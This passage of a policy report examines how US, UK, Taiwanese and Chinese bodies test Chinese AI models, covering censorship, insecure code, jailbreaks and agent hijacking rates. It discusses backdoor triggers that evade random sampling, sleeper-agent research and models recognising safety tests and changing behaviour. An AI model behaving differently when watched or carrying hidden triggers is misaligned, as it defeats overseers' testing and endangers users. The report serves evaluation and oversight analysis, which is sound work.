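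R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. Since CrowdStrike was running the bare model, this is direct evidence that some censorship is in the weights and remains when the model is hosted elsewhere.

More recently, Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, and that code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If the 19% is a relative increase, a model that normally writes flawed code 20% of the time would do so about 24% of the time. A customer would not notice this from a handful of its own programs. An evaluator would need about 1,900 programs for each kind of customer to have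 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have given the model negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. A Uyghur charity's website would be just as easy to hack whatever the cause, but a government needs to know the cause to judge whether a Chinese company is sabotaging its customers.

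### Backdoors and the limits of sampling

No published test appears to have shown a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a major Chinese model. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* does mention what looks like an intentionally hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers that the Chinese government controls. This claim is about ordinary software that contacts a server. It may be a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor in the weights.

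The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently. Then

probability of n trials without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

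p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000. After 30 it is about 10%.

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a developer has trained a model to insert a security flaw whenever the prompt contains a particular six-character string of lower-case letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such strings, so a tester who tries 3,000 of them at random has roughly a one in 700,000 chance of hitting the right one. The 0.1% limit would still be correct for ordinary users, but it would give no assurance against someone who knows the string.

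Some triggers would be less obscure. A saboteur might prefer the name of a ministry or a defence company, because the victim would then set off the backdoor without the saboteur's help. Testers can guess such triggers, much as CrowdStrike did with its list of organisations and places. If a model wrote 250 programs for a named ministry without a serious flaw, the upper limit on the rate of serious flaws for that ministry would be about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

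But the tester also has to recognise a failure. R1 writes flawed code in 19% of cases without any trigger, so a planted flaw would look like one more mistake. To detect it, the tester would have to guess the trigger, then compare large samples of code written with and without it. The House Homeland Security Committee was right to warn in its November report that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

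Three thousand clean trials of an American model such as GPT-5.5 don't rule out a rare trigger either, whether the developer put it there or someone tampered with the training data. An American agency may have reasons besides test results to trust an American company, such as contracts and the threat of prosecution. Governments such as Indonesia's and Brazil's have little of that leverage over American or Chinese developers.

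### When a model recognises the test

Sampling also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Neo Research, a Singapore lab that evaluates AI safety, examined whether Chinese models can tell the difference, using an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Neo Research attributed this to the models' general improvement.

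An American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives 60% for Kimi K2.6, its highest figure for a Chinese model. It also reports that the models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Chow's definition covers only recognition, which doesn't by itself show that the results are wrong. To show that, an evaluator would have to run the same scenario with and without the signs that it is a test, and compare what the model does.

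This probably matters least for the political tests. An evaluator's question about Tiananmen looks the same as an ordinary user's, and the censorship is visible in the answer. CrowdStrike's prompts also looked like everyday programming requests. The problem is more serious for staged scenarios, such as the simulated office CAISI uses for hijacking tests. If a model recognises that the office is fake and behaves better there, a low failure rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

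### Looking inside the weights

An evaluator who has the weights can also examine a model's internal activity as it runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a way to compare two models without deciding in advance what to look for. They fed both models the same text and recorded their internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They then trained a third, much simpler network to break this activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They reserved some features for each model alone, to capture the differences between the two.

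A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found a feature exclusive to Qwen that corresponded to alignment with the CCP. Strengthening or weakening this feature switched censorship and pro-government answers on or off. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the answers because it shows that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. The comparison also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and strengthening it produced claims of American superiority. CAISI's narrative test could not have found this because it doesn't count such claims.

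The method is still far from able to certify a model as safe. Jiralerspong and Bricken used models with 8 to 20 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K2. Their version finds more of the real differences than older versions but also raises more false alarms. It may also miss a backdoor, because the network learns from general web text and chat logs. If the trigger never appears in them, the pattern behind the backdoor may never become active and so never show up as a feature.

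Earlier work used comparisons of this kind to study "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a signal. But those researchers knew there was a backdoor and could compare the altered model with the original. DeepSeek publishes no certified clean copy of its models to compare against.

Anthropic used a similar comparison to track how evaluation awareness emerged during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Outsiders can run such comparisons on Qwen or Llama, but not on Claude.

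## Is an evaluator from a rival country a fair judge?

When CAISI released its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was "clear that American AI dominates". In the same announcement, CAISI claimed more narrowly that the best American model had beaten the best DeepSeek model on "almost every benchmark". A foreign reader can reject Lutnick's claim and still accept CAISI's scores if CAISI chose its comparisons fairly and others can repeat them.

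### Promoter and tester

CAISI's critics can draw their best argument from its founding instructions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the centre in June 2025, lists evaluating "adversary AI systems" among the centre's tasks, along with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". NIST left these tasks in place when the centre changed its name. CAISI also works regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs export controls and keeps the Entity List.

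CAISI also has a closer relationship with American developers than with Chinese ones. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One stated purpose of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so an American company can learn of a weakness privately and fix it before release. CAISI has announced no such agreement with a Chinese developer, and every model assessment on NIST's news list for the centre since June 2025 is of a Chinese model.

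Even if every number CAISI publishes is right, the effect is lopsided, because readers see American models mainly as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach. This imbalance has an innocent explanation. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, and American companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if the results became public.

Politicians may also influence what CAISI publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order into effect. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking that CAISI be free to keep publishing, partly because its research helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". That reason won't reassure readers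 who suspect the reports are meant to steer businesses away from Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the letter, so any pause was short or had exceptions.

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days. There is distrust within the United States as well. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. None of this is evidence that anyone altered a score.

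It is also hard to predict which way a biased evaluator would lean, so a sceptic can't correct for bias by adding a few points to every Chinese score. Lutnick wanted Chinese models to look weak, but an official who wants to restrict them would benefit more if they looked dangerous, which in cyber tests means scoring high. Shen (2026) wrote in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model's poor result in the joint British and American assessment challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models.

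### What the critics say

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored open models and has a stake in how governments treat them, but the essay contains the most detailed published criticism of CAISI's method.

Hartford's main criticism is that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights locally, which doesn't. This is partly right, because CAISI counted downloads as evidence of a growing risk, although downloading the weights doesn't send DeepSeek what the user types. But CAISI ran its tests on downloaded weights, so its results on hijacking and jailbreaks apply to people who self-host.

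Hartford suggests that doubters run the model on their own computer and watch the network traffic, which will show that the model sends nothing out. That result would be reassuring about a chatbot, but not about an agent with access to email. Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor, and CAISI didn't claim to have found one.

Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai appears to have answered CAISI's measurements directly. Chinese officials have mostly responded to accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce rejected those accusations and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused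 Washington of smearing the companies and of "AI hegemony". A Chinese official could easily extend that complaint to CAISI, but the complaint doesn't dispute any of CAISI's scores.

Chinese officials and state media cite foreign assessments when these are favourable. A week after CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Time magazine's list of the ten most influential AI companies, which included three Chinese firms. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that China's frequent appearance in international rankings reflected its progress in innovation, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI firms' rise reflects innovation progress* (2026). Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited evaluations that put Kimi K3 close to the leading closed models. The next day, UK AISI and CAISI reported that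 K3 was far behind in cyber. These claims can both be true, since the first concerns general ability and the second only cyber.

Z.ai seems to have accepted at least one of the evaluators' figures. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24.4%, the same figure UK AISI and CAISI had reported three weeks earlier. Z.ai may have copied the number instead of repeating the test, but it probably wouldn't have used a score it thought was unfair.

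### Are the comparisons fair?

CAISI chose the American models it used as the standard, and a generous choice could create a gap by itself. In 2025 it compared the best of four American models with the best of three from DeepSeek. In the table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 alone beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests, so the American lead didn't come from combining wins by different models that were each no better than DeepSeek's overall.

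The same table gives much less support to Lutnick's summary. V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the one American open-weight model in the table, on six. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven. Because gpt-oss is much smaller than either Chinese model, these results are weak evidence about the two countries' skill. But a buyer who needed open weights in late 2025 would not have concluded from CAISI's figures that American AI dominated.

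The 2025 cost claim also went further than its evidence. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it had compared them with only one, GPT-5-mini. Hartford misreads the claim as being about price per token, when CAISI had compared the cost of doing similar work. CAISI's later finding on V4 Pro is more convincing. CAISI published its rule for choosing the American model, which was to take the most cost-competitive one. That is the hardest comparison for DeepSeek, and V4 Pro was still cheaper on most benchmarks.

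Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of Mistral, and so made a weakness of open models look like a weakness of Chinese models. This overlooks gpt-oss, one of CAISI's four American reference models, which Hartford elsewhere calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". CAISI's summary gives a single compliance rate of 8% for the American models, against 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything, which is still far below 94%. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the comparison doesn't address Hartford's objection. The objection has since become stronger, because CAISI's published score tables for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no American open-weight models.

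A related complaint is that CAISI tests Chinese models without filters and American ones with them. CAISI discloses this in the GLM-5.2 report, but readers can't tell from the results whether Anthropic trains its models better than Z.ai does or just uses better filters.

CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without their outer filters in the capability tests, and it could have run the hijacking tests on those versions too. Comparing the results with GLM-5.2's would have isolated the effect of training. CAISI could also have tested GLM-5.2 behind a free filter such as Qwen3Guard, which Hartford recommends to anyone building a product on an open model. That test would have shown companies how much safer they could make GLM-5.2 at little cost.

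Hartford calls a benchmark that nobody else can run "advocacy research". For capability, that objection matters less than it seems, because eight of the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report are public. Without PortBench, the private one, GLM-5.2 still trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, 9 on the hacking puzzles and 17 on ExploitBench. The gap on the hacking puzzles is only about twice its standard error, but the other two are much too large to be due to chance.

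The objection is serious for the security findings. The hijacking test and both sets of malicious or sensitive questions are private, so outsiders can't rerun any of the tests behind CAISI's findings on hijacking and safeguards, apart from ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI has a good reason to keep dangerous biology questions secret, and attack scenarios stop being useful as tests once developers can train on them. But CAISI could publish a few retired examples so that readers can judge whether the questions were reasonable.

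### From a measured weakness to a national security risk

CAISI wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and American national security. Lutnick went further and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The press sometimes went further too. Tom's Hardware reported that the American models had won "in all tests", where CAISI had written "almost every".

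Others used the findings to call for bans. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. It also quotes the consultant Divyansh Kaushik, who compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". The House Homeland Security Committee opened its November 2026 report with the same comparison. The committee wrote that Congress had warned in 2012 about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but that mostly small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

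The comparison with Huawei works better for dependence than for control. A company that has built its products on GLM may find it expensive to switch. But a maker of network equipment usually keeps supplying updates and support, which give it a way into its customers' systems, whereas Z.ai can't alter or reach a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone has already downloaded. Z.ai could have hidden something in the weights beforehand, but CAISI has published no evidence that it did.

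A high hijacking rate is also a different problem from spying, because it means that anyone can easily attack the agent, whether they work for Beijing or a criminal gang. To judge whether this creates a national security risk, a government has to know whether important organisations run such agents, what those agents can reach, and whether other safeguards protect them. CAISI's tests don't measure any of this. The House committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) advises policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people use the models, which is where public evidence is most limited.

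Cyberattack ability poses a more direct risk, because criminals can use a capable model against American companies that have never adopted it. But an American open-weight model with the same ability would create the same risk, so the concern applies to publishing weights in general rather than to China specifically.

Some in China see American evaluations of Chinese models as lobbying. The magazine 文化纵横 (Beijing Cultural Review) translated a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The magazine's editors wrote in a preface, carried in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), that such "security threats" ultimately serve to persuade the American state to suppress China. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 after 22 days. With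 only three days, it would have to drop many of its tests or the checks on its own setup, which would make the results easier to dismiss.

### How the reports have changed

CAISI's later reports read much less like advocacy than its first, which had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title and a quotation from a minister near the top. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, ten weeks later, had neither, and it described "growing depth" in China's AI sector. In May 2026 CAISI wrote in a heading that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar ability. In July it called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed" and judged the model probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. It also listed Z.ai's claims beside its own findings and commented where the two differed.

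Of these findings, the one on cost is the best evidence of fairness, because a department that wants the world to buy American AI had nothing to gain from it. CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test on which V4 had done badly, from the results it published for GLM-5.2, which an evaluator choosing tests to embarrass Chinese developers would not have done.

This is good evidence that CAISI will publish some results its minister might not like. It is weaker evidence of impartiality, since nobody outside can see what CAISI tested and didn't publish. Some omissions are visible, though. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro had no hijacking or jailbreak results, although both were headline findings of the first DeepSeek evaluation seven months earlier. CAISI did include DeepSeek V4 in the security tests for its GLM-5.2 report that July. A calmer tone also doesn't mean that the 2025 measurements were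 wrong. Lutnick's remarks don't change how often R1-0528 followed a planted instruction, and anyone who doubts the result can still download that model and attack it.

### What a sceptical reader can check

| Finding | What an outsider can do | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model's score on a public test | Download the weights and repeat the test with CAISI's settings | Details of the setup that CAISI didn't publish |
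| An American model's score on a public test | Test the version on sale | Scores from versions without filters |
| The lag in months | Compare it with other published estimates | CAISI's data on 35 models and its method of fitting them |
| Hijacking and refusal rates | Run similar tests on the same weights | CAISI's private tasks and its grading |
| Agreement with Chinese Communist Party claims | Ask similar questions | Which claims CAISI flagged, and why |
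| That CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance | Nothing, unless CAISI publishes the list beforehand | CAISI's word |
| A risk to national security | Ask who uses the models, and for what | Secret intelligence and political judgement |

Outsiders can check CAISI's claims about Chinese models more thoroughly than its claims about American ones. A laboratory in Beijing can repeat the ExploitBench run on Kimi K3, now that Moonshot has published the weights, but not the runs on the leading American models, because UK AISI and CAISI didn't name those models and tested them without the filters that the public versions have. The gap between the two countries on ExploitBench therefore depends partly on a score that only the evaluators and the American developers can confirm. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is easier to check, since fixing ordinary software bugs rarely sets off a safety filter.

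CAISI also changes its reports after publication. Its pages on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 carry a later "updated" date but no account of what changed. A ministry that relies on a report should keep a copy.

Repeating CAISI's exact test isn't cheap, but a rough version is enough to check a large claimed difference. A tester who writes 30 malicious requests and applies a common jailbreak should see R1-0528 comply with about 28 of them if CAISI's 94% is right, and with two or three if the model refuses as often as the American ones. Different requests would shift both numbers, but hardly enough to confuse the two cases. Outsiders can check CAISI's favorable findings in the same way. The 31 hijacking attacks that failed against GLM-5.2 came from public sources, so a university could plant them in its own invented emails. A single success would show that the model's perfect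 record doesn't extend to other settings.

A reader who trusts neither government could test R1-0528 on a rented server for an afternoon and be confident that it was easy to jailbreak. But a rough replication can't measure small differences, such as whether V4 is six months behind or eight. To confirm the eight-month estimate, the reader would need CAISI's task-by-task results.

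## What have other governments found, and how does China test models?

UK AISI has published the most detailed government test of Chinese models outside the United States. Its post about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never mentions China. UK AISI treats both simply as open-weight models that criminals could misuse, and repeats official British advice that organisations should improve their basic cyber defences. Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five Chinese apps in 2025 and urged the public not to download them. The British test is a more useful check on CAISI's results than Taiwan's because it covers some of the same models.

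### Tests outside the United States

UK AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. UK AISI's results also ease the concern that a tight token limit could favour one country's models. It allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. When it ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the same closed models were still closest to GLM-5.2.

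On the simulated company network, V4 Pro didn't get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber even when it came out. On long attacks, V4 Pro is therefore more than seven months behind the best models, a longer lag than UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

The two governments' cost comparisons differ widely. UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In CAISI's comparison, V4 was at most 53% cheaper than its American rival. Both can be right, because UK AISI chose the closed model with the most similar cyber skill, while CAISI chose the most cost-competitive American model it could find. CAISI's figure is more relevant to a buyer willing to use a small American model.

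UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to make Chinese models look bad. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on leading systems in general, whereas CAISI's published model assessments are all of Chinese models. But the two bodies aren't fully independent, since they tested Kimi K3 together.

Taiwan's inspection had two parts, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The National Security Bureau first checked the apps against 15 indicators from a Taiwanese security standard for mobile software. The indicators include excessive permissions, data sharing and the collection of biometric data.

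| App | Developer | Indicators violated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

Common violations included requesting the user's location, collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. These are good reasons to be careful with the apps, but they don't apply to someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a private server. The reported results include no American or European app, and many apps ask for location data, so the counts can't show whether Chinese chatbots are worse than others. DeepSeek had the fewest violations, yet it was the only one of the five that Taiwan had already banned from government devices.

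For the second part, the bureau used ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center to judge what the apps wrote. It reported examples but no scores. One app said that China's central government currently governs Taiwan, which is false whatever one thinks about sovereignty. The bureau also counted "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" as disinformation, although that is a political position.

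The bureau's most alarming finding is that the models could "launch remote code execution" in some circumstances. This could mean that they write attack code when asked, as many models do, or that an attacker could run code through the app, which would be much worse. The reported results don't show which is meant. Three days later, a deputy minister said that government agencies are not allowed to use any Chinese AI applications, the Taipei Times reported.

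Other governments have acted mainly on legal grounds. Taiwan's bureau lists Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that have warned against Chinese AI models or banned some. The main worry it describes is that the apps send personal data to companies in China, which must give data to the authorities on request. A regulator can reach that conclusion by reading a privacy policy and Chinese law, without testing a model.

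Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but only on writing attack code. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has looked at political guidance in Chinese models. It is hard to find published tests of a named Chinese model by the AI institutes of South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Australia, Canada or India, or by the EU's AI Office. The Singapore results on evaluation awareness come from Neo Research, a private lab.

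| Evaluator | What it tested | Main concern | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack ability | Method, average scores, costs, limitations |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Writing attack code | Results and a correction |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Five apps | Data collection, political content | Violations per app, sample statements |

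None of these evaluators seems to have published a score for how well a model works in the local language. A hospital in São Paulo would probably want that score first, and it can't infer it from a hacking test in English.

### Registration and the national standard

Since 2023, companies in China have had to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records from the registry, up to November 2025. The filing process usually takes two to five months.

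Despite its size, the registry is of limited use to foreigners. It generally lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and a buyer can't tell from it whether anyone examined V4 Pro. It also leaves out companies' internal use and overseas operations. Its purpose is to monitor how AI affects public debate and social stability inside China.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what a safe service must do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting separatism, harming the national image and promoting violence. Another nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include privacy violations, unfair competition and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The list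 has no separate entry for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it covers other content that Chinese law prohibits.

Assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types. The main measure is

qualified rate = sampled answers containing none of the 31 risks / all sampled answers

and it must be at least 90%. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values types, or 400 in total. Suppose the assessor uses exactly 2,000 questions, keeps to those minimum numbers and samples everything. A model could then give unacceptable answers to half of the 400 core-values questions and still pass, provided the rest were fine. The most heavily censored Chinese models are much stricter than that, so the pass mark alone doesn't explain their behaviour.

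Another rule may explain more of the party claims that CAISI counted. Developers must make a model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. To check this, they need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't comply by training the model to avoid China altogether. Because the answers must also be acceptable, developers have a reason to train the model to make this kind of claim.

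The pass mark also applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet it just by adding a filter to an uncensored model. This is probably one reason some of the slant remains when a foreign company hosts the weights. The rule doesn't explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, since the question banks must cover every language the service supports.

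Taiwan's inspectors and China's assessors would mark some answers in opposite ways, and a developer can't fix this by making the model more accurate. Taiwan's inspectors counted an answer as disinformation if it called Taiwan part of China, but one that called Taiwan an independent country would probably fail the Chinese standard as separatism.

The two sides agree more about security. Under the standard, developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and remove any they find, for example by retraining. They must also have a process for repeating their own safety assessment after important updates. But these checks give a foreign government little assurance, because developers carry them out themselves. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also helped draft the standard, as companies often do with technical standards. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely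 Chinese developers compete and how fast they release models.

Until recently, China's system had no obvious step for checking weights before they went abroad. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain overseas transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

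Registration could let officials stop a dangerous release, but the announcement doesn't make registration depend on a safety test. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the rules can't affect existing copies of GLM-5.3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the earlier releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials hadn't considered their open distribution an unacceptable risk.

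### What Chinese testers report

China's official counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Carnegie found no sign that the association was set up to test frontier models itself, and other organisations do that testing.

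The most important is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, gives the details:

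- When non-experts asked for attack code, the models produced code that worked in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

A Chinese state body published these serious criticisms of Chinese models two months before CAISI's first report on DeepSeek. They make it harder to dismiss CAISI's findings on safeguards as American propaganda. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* names the three companies but notes that most of the reported results are anonymous, which makes them less useful to a buyer. A company that uses one of the nine Qwen models can't find out whether its model is one of the two high-risk ones.

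CAICT has a practical reason for this, because companies volunteer their models for its regular tests, which can earn them certificates, and fewer would do so if bad results became public. CAISI also keeps its results on American companies' unreleased models private. Each government's testers are more discreet about their own country's companies, so a third country should use the American reports to learn about Chinese models' weaknesses, but look elsewhere for the weaknesses of American models.

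CAICT expanded its programme in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. Its first results that year covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new programme.

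Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners have built a hacking benchmark, PACEbench, that includes working defences, which UK AISI's simulated networks lack. None of the seven frontier models they tested got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that the models of the time weren't yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 and the best American models are far more capable, but the benchmark would be a good way to measure how much the defences still help. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese ones.

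Unlike Chinese state bodies, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI publishes comparisons of Chinese and American models. In the third quarter of 2025, it tracked models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its safeguard tests. On a separate honesty test, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

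The safeguard result agrees with CAISI's finding that leading American models are harder to misuse. But Concordia also tracked Google, whose models didn't consistently reach the same standard. The best safeguards therefore belonged to two companies, not to American developers in general. CAISI's comparisons with GLM-5.2 can't show this difference among American developers, because they used only models from those two companies.

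Headlines from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggest that safety results became more mixed in 2026. Concordia reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. It had launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so some of the rise may come from a change in method.

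No Chinese government body seems to have published an assessment comparable to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek for an American model. This may be partly because regulators care most about services offered to the Chinese public. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, warn that China lacks good ways to monitor foreign open-source models for backdoors, and propose a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. Such a centre could test OpenAI's gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo much as CAISI tests GLM, but it could test the leading closed models only through their public services, with filters in place.

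### What the developers disclose

Z.ai provides more safety information than most Chinese developers, though most of them provide little. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai had joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in sharing more about how it assesses risks. The reviewers also praised safety practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, but no Chinese company was in the top three. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

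Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026 was a real change in practice. The company also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The ledger may have done more good than the delay, since users of the model can't exploit flaws that have been fixed. But two weeks isn't long enough for most organisations to install the fixes.

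Outsiders also can't tell what Z.ai learned from the safety checks. Its page for the released model, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model's abilities with those of seven others and explains the test settings in detail. Z.ai reports how well the model attacks software, but the page gives no results for refusals or for resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, offers two explanations. The more convincing one is that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules. Since those rules are mostly about content, labs have little official reason to publish a hijacking score. The other, which the Asia Society heard from people at Chinese labs and others, is that American chip restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing. This may be true of research on new safeguards,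 but basic tests are cheap. CAISI used only 30 malicious requests to test GLM-5.2's refusals, and ten runs of UK AISI's network attack would cost about $460 at GLM-5.2's prices.

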